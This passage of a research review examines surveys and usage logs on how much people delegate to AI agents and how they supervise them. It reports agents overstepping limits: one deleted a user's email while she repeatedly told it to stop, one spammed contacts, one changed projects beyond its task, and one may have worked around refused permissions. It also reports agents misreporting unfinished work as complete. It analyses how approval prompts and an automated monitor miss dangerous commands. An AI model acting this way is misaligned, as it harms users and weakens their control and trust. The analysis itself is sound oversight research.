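| Making investment decisions | 14 | 53 | 33 |

An assistant was the most popular choice in nine of the ten scenarios. EY stresses how many people would let AI act, and a third of the public is a large market for a company that sells customer service agents. But the figures support Shneiderman's position at least as well.

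Another EY result counts against Maes's argument that overload would lead people to delegate. When EY asked what benefits people looked for from organisations' use of AI, 57 per cent chose faster service and 57 per cent lower prices, but only 25 per cent chose having fewer decisions to make. People may want to finish their chores faster without wanting someone else to make the choices.

### The same purchase in different words

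Wording can matter a great deal in surveys about shopping. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, announced one set of results under the headline *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*. The underlying survey, PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026), covered 2,299 US adults in November and December 2025. It found that 70 per cent were at least somewhat interested in an agent for planning travel, and 69 per cent in one for grocery shopping. People who are somewhat interested in an agent may not be willing to use it or give it a credit card.

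The survey also found that 49 per cent of interested consumers would let an agent complete both routine purchases and large ones that need research. This figure excludes consumers who had no interest. If about 69 per cent were interested, as with groceries, that would be about 34 per cent of all consumers.

PYMNTS Intelligence also described an appealing product, an imaginary assistant that notices what people need before they ask, weighs the options and acts in line with their preferences. This description gave respondents little reason to think about mistakes. YouGov, a commercial polling company, instead drew attention to the missing safeguard in June 2026, when it asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do "without any human review or oversight". Only 28 per cent said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase.

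| Survey | Respondents | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence | US consumers interested in agents | Would you let an agent complete routine and large purchases? | 49% |
| YouGov | US adult citizens | Would you let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight? | 28% |
| EY | Adults in 23 markets | Would you rather have AI shop for household items by itself than assist you or not be involved? | 19% |
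| EY | Adults in 23 markets | Have you used an AI agent to buy products in the past six months? | 10% |

The table paraphrases the survey questions. The results are compatible because each question concerns a different act and describes it differently. Adding a middle option also makes a large difference. A person who would accept an agent if the only alternative were doing all her own shopping may still choose an assistant when that is an option. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording only by giving different versions of a question to random halves of the same sample, and none of these surveys did so.

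The choice of respondents can matter even more. In the YouGov survey, 52 per cent of people who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase, compared with 8 per cent of people who never used it. Excluding people who never use AI, as Wheeler and colleagues did, would therefore raise the overall figure. YouGov weighted its sample to match the population by age, education, past votes and other characteristics, but it drew the sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys. If these people use AI more than others of the same age and education, even the 28 per cent may be too high.

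### Which tasks people welcome handing over

Despite these differences, people are consistently most willing to delegate tasks that are easy to check and do little harm if they go wrong. Popular choices include scheduling appointments, translating, finding discounts and dealing with customer service. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's forum, participants still favoured agents for low-risk tasks after hearing from experts, so this preference is probably more than a first reaction.

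People least want AI involved in emotional and spiritual matters. Mental health came last in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. In the 2025 Pew survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73 per cent wanted it to play none in advising people about their faith. In the YouGov survey, 69 per cent of parents would definitely not let AI be their child's main friend or companion. People may also object to sending software to a conversation in their place, which would explain why the meeting avatar was the only one of EY's scenarios that a majority rejected.

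Despite this reluctance, some people do talk to AI about their feelings. Thirteen per cent of the Americans in YouGov's survey, and 23 per cent of those under 30, had told a chatbot about a problem or secret that they had told nobody else. In EY's survey, 17 per cent of people had talked with AI about their feelings or mental health in the previous six months. People can do this and still want little automation, because they use the chatbot as a listener and do the thinking and feeling themselves. This is closer to the assistance that nearly everyone asked for in the open answers about emotional distress.

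People have a different reason to oppose AI decisions about what happens to a person, since the person affected often did not choose the software. Of YouGov's respondents, 55 per cent would definitely not let AI decide without oversight whether to hire them, and 61 per cent of workers would definitely not let it decide on layoffs. Keeping a human in charge raises acceptance less here than it does for shopping. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that only 34 per cent would allow AI to assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and only 26 per cent would allow this for parole decisions.

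Findings about health conflict the most. It was the most popular of PYMNTS Intelligence's scenarios, with 71 per cent at least somewhat interested. But it was among the less popular areas for Wheeler and colleagues, and participants in the Stanford forum were cautious about it. PYMNTS Intelligence asked about managing "health and wellness", which suggests reminders and exercise plans. Wheeler and colleagues included possible diagnoses, and YouGov asked parents about decisions on their child's medical treatment, which 58 per cent would definitely not leave to AI. Many people would probably accept the reminders but refuse to delegate treatment decisions, so a single figure for health is misleading.

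People's willingness to delegate similarly varies among financial tasks. In EY's survey, 36 per cent would let AI redeem discounts by itself, where the worst outcome is a missed saving, but only 14 per cent would let it make investment decisions. Wheeler and colleagues' participants were also more divided on personal finance than the average rating suggests. They wanted AI to do everything in 17.0 per cent of the ratings and nothing in 18.7 per cent.

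Respondents were relatively willing to delegate travel in both surveys that asked about it as a whole, but travel too combines very different tasks. Wheeler and colleagues grouped booking flights and hotels with writing a packing list and choosing a restaurant, and they had too few ratings of each task to compare them reliably. We therefore can't tell from their average of 2.40 whether the traveller with the cancelled flight would let an agent buy her a non-refundable ticket or only write her packing list.

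## What experienced users of agents report

Most of the people in these surveys had to imagine an agent, but many software developers use one every day. They regularly decide what to hand over, when to step in and what to approve. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. Its report, *Agents on a leash* (2026), found that 59 per cent used agents at work, up from 31 per cent in the company's 2025 survey, and that daily use had risen from 14 to 37 per cent. The share who used no AI at all also rose, from 14 to 21 per cent, so the two groups of respondents may have differed.

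Developers delegate to agents under unusually good conditions because they can often read and test what an agent has produced, and restore an earlier version if it is wrong. A traveller, by contrast, can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket. Tasks that developers report being comfortable delegating may therefore be too risky for people without these safeguards.

### What developers keep and what they hand over

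*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited 124 mainly through LinkedIn and the other 79 through Prolific. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, most because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast. Respondents had used agents for a median of one year, and about half used them daily.

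The most common reason developers gave for working without an agent was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier (59 per cent), and 38 per cent kept tasks when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the work itself. Both reasons should matter less as agents improve. But 51 per cent kept tasks because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and a better agent doesn't remove that reason. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with an AI assistant learned less, which suggests that this reason is sound.

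Wu and colleagues had planned to ask about autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five roles, which range from operator to observer. Pilot participants found the roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Fifty-three per cent of developers gave testing a 4 or 5 and 51 per cent gave documentation the same, compared with 39 per cent for security and compliance and 34 per cent for planning. Developers disagreed about every activity. For example, 12 per cent supervised testing closely, and 13 per cent let agents plan independently.

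More than half of the developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. In terms of Horvitz's rule, more developers stepped in because the agent was wrong about what they wanted than because it was about to do serious harm.

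Approval prompts are poorly suited to catching misunderstandings, the more common problem. A request to edit a file shows the developer which file will change, but not that the agent is solving the wrong problem. This may be why 57 per cent wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Prompts are still useful for preventing rarer destructive actions, since deleting one database can do more harm than many misunderstandings.

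### Where Microsoft's developers draw the line

The largest survey of the limits developers set on AI took place at Microsoft in July 2025. Researchers emailed 8,000 of the company's developers and received 1,193 responses, 860 of them valid. The developers said where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work, and what they did not want it to handle and why. Two papers use these data, and their matching response counts show that they describe the same survey.

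*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to describe 22 systems that developers wanted. One would notice when a code change made the documentation out of date and draft a correction. Another would sort customers' support requests and draft replies, but never send them. The researchers call this pattern "bounded delegation", because developers wanted AI to do the tedious work around their craft but not the craft itself. It closely resembles bounded autonomy. Four conditions came up repeatedly: the AI should stay within a stated area of authority, show its sources, admit uncertainty and have access only to what it needs.

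*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) measures how much autonomy these developers would accept from AI. It covers the 448 who had written enough to be classified. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models' classifications. At level 1 the AI does nothing, and at level 2 it makes suggestions. At level 3 it can do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it. At level 4 it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, and at level 5 it acts alone.

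Developers accepted level 3 at most in 74 per cent of the answers, level 4 (an optional veto) in 10 per cent, and level 5 (full automation) in 16 per cent. Oddly, fewer answers accepted level 4 than level 5, perhaps because people who write only a sentence or two about a task seldom think to mention a veto. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the typical limit was level 2. One developer did not want AI to help mentor people because "relationships are important".

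The two papers, both by Choudhuri and colleagues, differ on how long these limits will last. *To Copilot and Beyond* argues that developers base the limits on their professional identity, even for tasks that AI could plausibly do, so better models are unlikely to change them. The later paper says that the next model may well change them, and it gives some reason to expect this, because developers with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy from it. Those who identified more strongly with a task accepted less, but the effect was small.

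The answers are also more than a year old. When researchers surveyed Microsoft developers again in August 2026, 89.1 per cent said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit" in their daily work, according to *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). Developers who rely on AI this much may now accept more autonomy from it than they did in July 2025.

### Does the person or the task decide?

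In Wu and colleagues' study, developers' autonomy ratings for 11 activities varied more with the developer than with the activity. Differences between developers, such as some giving high ratings throughout, account for an estimated 27.6 per cent of the variance (margin of error 22.7 to 32.7 per cent). Differences between activities, such as some receiving high ratings from nearly everyone, account for an estimated 2.1 per cent (0.4 to 4.8 per cent).

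Variance is measured in squared units, which exaggerates the contrast. Judging by the square root of 27.6/2.1, developers typically differ from one another about 3.6 times as much as activities do.

Knowing who the developer is helps predict a rating much more than knowing the activity, but the two together leave 70.3 per cent of the variance unexplained. That remainder includes differences in what individual developers delegate, since one may let an agent write tests but not plans while a colleague does the reverse. It also includes careless answers and anything else the survey did not measure.

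This seems to conflict with studies that emphasize the type of task. In the Microsoft survey, the odds that a developer would accept a higher level of autonomy were about a third as large for mentoring, communication and similar work as for writing and fixing code, and 1.67 times as large for testing, code review and security as for writing and fixing code. Wheeler and colleagues likewise found that people wanted much less automation for mental health than for travel.

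Most of the conflict disappears once one separates whether the average differs between tasks, which an odds ratio shows, from how much of the disagreement those averages explain, which a share of variance shows. The Microsoft data and Wu and colleagues' survey are similar on both. In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, the type of task, the developer's feelings about it and the developer's measured traits together explain 7 per cent of the variance. Allowing each developer a personal baseline raises this to 49 per cent. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that two otherwise similar developers, picked at random, differ slightly more than the most and least trusted kinds of work do.

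Wu and colleagues asked only about parts of software development, and only people who already used agents. A survey would probably find larger differences between tasks if it included comforting a bereaved colleague, and larger differences between people if it included developers who had given up on agents. But a wider range of tasks may not change the result much. WORKBank covered many more kinds of work, and differences between tasks still explained little of the variation in ratings. However, its workers rated only tasks from their own jobs.

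Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation: the task may determine how much autonomy people accept in principle, while habit and convenience determine how much they grant in practice. Many agents also apply one permission setting to a whole session, which would make a developer's ratings more alike across activities. This is plausible, but the Microsoft survey asked what people wanted over the next one to three years, and individual differences were larger there too.

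Some of the person's apparent influence may come from how people answer, since one developer may choose a 4 where another with the same view would choose a 3. At Microsoft, developers often mentioned several tasks in one answer, so one general phrase could raise or lower the level for all of them.

Broad labels such as "testing" also hide differences that developers care about. A test on a live customer database can do far more damage than one on a spare laptop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers specific permissions instead. It draws on interviews with 18 users of coding agents, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all of these 107 (98.1 per cent) were more willing to let an agent read files without changing them than to grant other permissions, but 69.2 per cent were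 less willing to let it delete files. And 56.1 per cent would never give it administrator rights, which allow it to change anything on the computer.

The question encouraged people to contrast permissions, so these figures may overstate the differences. They still suggest that developers agree more about which actions are dangerous than about how much to trust an agent with a given type of work. A company could reasonably set firm limits on deletion and administrator rights for everyone while letting each developer decide how independently an agent writes tests.

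### How carefully developers check

In Stack Overflow's survey, 63 per cent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 per cent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Only 59 per cent used agents, so the 60 per cent figure must either be a share of agent users or include people answering hypothetically.

People who require an agent to ask for approval may not examine each request. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent required approval or a warning before risky actions, yet 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved actions this way, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore little evidence that a developer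 also checks the agent's actions. This matters because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in the finished code.

The 61 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes people who approve Web searches without close review but study every deletion. For any single type of action, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that skipping close review can be sensible when an action is familiar and low-risk.

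Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy per cent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard of and how many requests they approved. People who notice problems may prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

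Salerno and colleagues' interviews help explain why people stop reading approval requests. One developer said that approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. In the survey, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent approved requests by default. Logs from Claude Code show that users approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts, but can't show how many they read.

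The answers were also inconsistent. Seventy per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully. Some may have set strict limits beforehand and then stopped reading the remaining requests. Others may have based their answer to the general question on how they think a responsible developer behaves.

Reading an agent's requests carefully doesn't prevent every problem either. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or got around the refusal. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task didn't call for.

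### Less work, but demanding supervision

Eighty-three per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that agents reduced their workload. But 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. Both can be true, since a developer may spend fewer hours on a project and find those hours more tiring. The activity that respondents most often rated as highly demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59 per cent).

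Checking is hard partly because agents' reports can be wrong. Forty-one per cent of developers often found that an agent had reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Developers can also misjudge how much time they save. Wu and colleagues cite a study of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced programmers thought the tools had made them faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may well be gone, but timing people is still more reliable than asking them. The 83 per cent figure is better evidence that developers feel relieved of work than that they finish sooner.

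Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 written answers into four categories, and an answer could belong to several.

| What developers wanted | What it includes | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Getting the work right and checking it | 66% |
| Visibility | Showing what the agent does and why | 35% |
| Limits | Permissions, checkpoints and protection of sensitive data | 34% |
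| Reversibility | Backups, undo and isolated test environments | 19% |

At least one of the last three appeared in 59 per cent of the answers. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". This standard is sensible because developers can tolerate more mistakes when they can see and undo them.

The answers depended on the question, though. Ninety developers also said what one thing they would fix or add to their agents, and only 12 per cent of them mentioned limits, compared with 32 per cent when the question was about autonomy. Reliability came up about equally often in both. Developers seem to want reliability in any case, but limits mainly as a condition of delegating more.

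### Users of general-purpose agents

People who give an agent access to their email or messages often have fewer safeguards than programmers do. Some of the best-documented accounts come from users of OpenClaw, the agent that the Virginia Tech students tried. A WIRED journalist used it for a week to watch incoming messages, find interesting research, order groceries and negotiate deals, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *I Loved My OpenClaw AI Agent-Until It Turned on Me*.

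Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw send him a digest of relevant news at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The digest went only to Boyd, so a bad one would have wasted a minute of his time. Access to iMessage let the agent's mistakes reach other people, and he could not undo messages they had already read.

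Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had more reason for confidence. She had come to trust OpenClaw after it managed a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. A screenshot that Willison reproduced shows her telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and said she had to "run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

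*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue later called this a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was much larger than the test one. When a session grows too long for a language model to process, the software compresses the earlier part, which probably removed her instruction to ask first. She had also tried beforehand to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A limit enforced by a separate program, like Hedwig's firm rules, would not have depended on the model's memory.

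Boyd and Yue regretted actions that went wrong, so their cases differ from delegation regret. Both started with a limited task and then gave the agent more access. Yue's trust was reasonable for the test inbox, but weeks of success there were weak evidence of how the agent would handle a much larger one.

Such accounts show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, but few people would share a post about a morning digest arriving as usual. Surveys of volunteers have a milder form of the same problem. Wu and colleagues' 83 per cent leaves out developers who tried agents and gave up, some of whom presumably found that agents added to their work. Comparisons within a group of volunteers, such as how closely the same people check code versus actions, are usually less sensitive to who took part.

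*What 81,000 people want from AI*, by Anthropic, is the largest collection of users' own accounts. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and it received 80,508 interviews from 159 countries. The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude assigned each person to one main category. The most common wish, at 18.8 per cent, was for AI to take over routine tasks so that people could do more valuable work. Another 13.5 per cent mainly wanted help managing their lives, including schedules and mental load, and 11.1 per cent wanted more free time.

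Many people first talked about productivity, then gave a different reason when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone might want to automate email, for example, to spend more time with family. This fits Maes's argument about car repair, since people may hand over a chore no matter how good the tools for it become. The most common concern was unreliability (26.7 per cent), and 21.9 per cent worried about human autonomy, for example that AI would make decisions without oversight or leave people passive.

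These interviews are weaker evidence about agents than their number suggests. The participants were active users of Claude who chose to take part, and most of what they described was not delegation to an agent. Someone imagining a magic wand also doesn't have to consider mistakes, cost or supervision. Half of the participants mentioned saving time as a benefit, but about 18 per cent complained that the savings were illusory, because they had to check the AI's work or because others came to expect more of them. Nearly all of those who complained said they had already experienced this.

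## What usage records show about supervision

Companies that run agents can check what developers say about supervising them, because their software records what an agent does and when a user approves, refuses or interrupts it. Most of the published records come from Anthropic and from Perplexity, an AI search company that offers a browser with a built-in agent. Both decide what to measure and publish, and both have a commercial interest in people delegating more.

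### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn on automatic approval. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

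Both figures can rise if people change how they supervise. A user who is asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is her only way to stop the agent before it finishes. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in.

The shift to automatic approval probably doesn't explain the entire rise in interruptions. Suppose sessions with and without automatic approval have similar numbers of turns. Increasing its use from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions would then raise interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns only if people interrupted about 21 per cent of turns with automatic approval and 1 per cent without it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

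The experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. They may have been keen to delegate from the start, while people who disliked the agent stopped using it before they became experienced.

Interruptions are also imperfect evidence of careful watching. Claude itself classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 per cent of cases, the user supplied a correction or missing technical information. But in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14 per cent the user had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users did not interrupt 91 per cent of turns, but a log doesn't show whether they were watching and satisfied or not watching at all.

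Claude Code also stops on its own to hand control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

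Most turns are too short to need much supervision, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. They then became somewhat shorter as new users arrived. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to software teams, measured whole Claude Code sessions and found a similar pattern. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes.

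Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. But a developer who needs the work to be right has good reason to check in sooner at that success rate, and many tasks are too short to need hours of autonomous work.

### What people hand over

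Records of delegation outside programming are scarcer. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by Harvard and Perplexity, examined use of the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. It classified requests from 100,000 users, counting only requests in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, such as email. Productivity, which includes editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36 per cent of requests. Learning and research made up 21 per cent, media and entertainment 16 per cent, and shopping 10 per cent. Fifty-five per cent of requests were for personal use.

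People mostly gave the agent tasks that could do little harm. Six of the ten most common tasks involved finding or summarising information, for example about products or research, and none of the ten was a purchase or a booking. Of the requests about flights, 93 per cent included a search for flights. This pattern agrees with the surveys, in which people were most willing to delegate tasks that are easy to check. It may also reflect the limits of a 2025 agent, since people stop asking for things that fail.

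Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9 per cent. Some students may have wanted answers and others only an explanation. Perplexity had given students early access and promoted Comet on campuses, which probably raised the figure.

Enthusiasts are also overrepresented in these data. People who had access before the general release were about a third of Comet's users but made two-thirds of the agent requests. The data don't measure how much supervision users wanted. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet's agent runs on its own once started, while ChatGPT Agent asks the user before sensitive operations. Yang and colleagues warn against inferring any particular balance of automation and augmentation, because someone may split up a job and give the agent only a few parts.

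Perplexity has since released a more independent agent called Computer. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to Computer and to Perplexity's search product. Computer worked alone for 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. People using Computer devoted more of their follow-up requests to things like verifying or extending the result. So people who delegate a whole task may still check the work, but after the agent has finished.

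### Automation, augmentation and who decides

Anthropic regularly classifies conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as automation or augmentation. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that 52 per cent of conversations in November 2025 were augmentation and 45 per cent automation, whereas automation had been slightly ahead in the previous report. Anthropic said that product changes, such as letting Claude create files, might have caused the reversal. Augmentation rose to 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Because product changes may shift the split, it is weak evidence of whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude", although Anthropic's web page says the data show this.

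The definition of automation matters even more. If someone asks Claude to edit an email, reads the result and asks for a more casual version, Anthropic counts the conversation as automation, even though they checked every draft. Using the Human Agency Scale, Shao, Zhao and colleagues counted 18.2 per cent of conversations in spring 2026 as automation. Most of the difference between 45 and 18 per cent probably comes from the definitions rather than a change in what people did.

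In June, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with its chatbot and Cowork, an agent for other kinds of office work. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the chatbot or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points when the products ran on the same family of models, so Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model. However, people choose the product, and someone who wants to delegate a whole blog post may open Claude Code for that reason.

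The same report links the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Those who delegated more were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and about as likely as others to say they learned more with AI. These self-reports are weak evidence that delegation doesn't harm skills, since Shen and Tamkin needed a quiz to find what their programmers had failed to learn.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the best evidence on who decides what in coding. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This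 is close to the division that Licklider proposed in 1960.

Each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent. The number was about 12 for experts in the task and five for novices, so the people best able to supervise the agent also got more work out of each prompt. But the language model rated expertise partly by how precise people's directions were, and precise directions may be easier for an agent to follow through many actions.

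These percentages don't measure how important the decisions were. An execution decision to delete a database matters more than a planning decision about the colour of a button. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all of Claude Code's work than in the sessions studied.

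### How Claude Code stopped asking

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's response, an automated check that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without this check. A second AI model reviews most other actions, such as running commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass tends to block uncertain actions, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged.

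In one example, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. The check is meant to block actions like this, which the user has not clearly authorised. In terms of Horvitz's rule, it has to estimate both how much harm the action could do and how likely the user is to want it. The second estimate is harder, and in most of the failures Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

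Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option. On 7 August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use it by default from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change this too. When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

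Anthropic's first argument was that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented. That approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The settings people chose are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Many developers had evidently decided that the prompts weren't worth answering, which is consistent with what developers told Wu and colleagues about approving actions without close review.

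To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check stopped 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also gave figures for where the testers and the check disagreed, which are enough to fill in the whole table.

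| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check alone. A human reviewer is useful as a second check only if she notices things that the software misses.

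They also did worse as prompts accumulated, stopping about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had the habit of clicking through, or may not have recognised the danger.

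### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work for longer. The experiment also gave testers little reason to be careful, because they worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm their own files. A developer whose customer database was at risk would probably stop more than 13.6 per cent of bad commands. It is hard to guess how many more, but she would have to stop them at more than six times the testers' rate to match the check.

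A catch rate also has to be read with the false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. An earlier version of auto mode, tested on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. But it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

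Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But people had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as sessions with manual approval, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall.

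The independent programmer and writer Simon Willison accepted the main conclusion, writing that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about that risk. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which would limit the damage even if neither a person nor software noticed a bad command.

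### What kind of control is left

These results weaken one argument for control, that people are safer if an agent asks them before each action. A prompt lets the user refuse, but that does little good if she doesn't refuse when it matters. The prompt may even do harm by making her feel responsible and in charge while dangerous commands go through. People similarly liked having a little control in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

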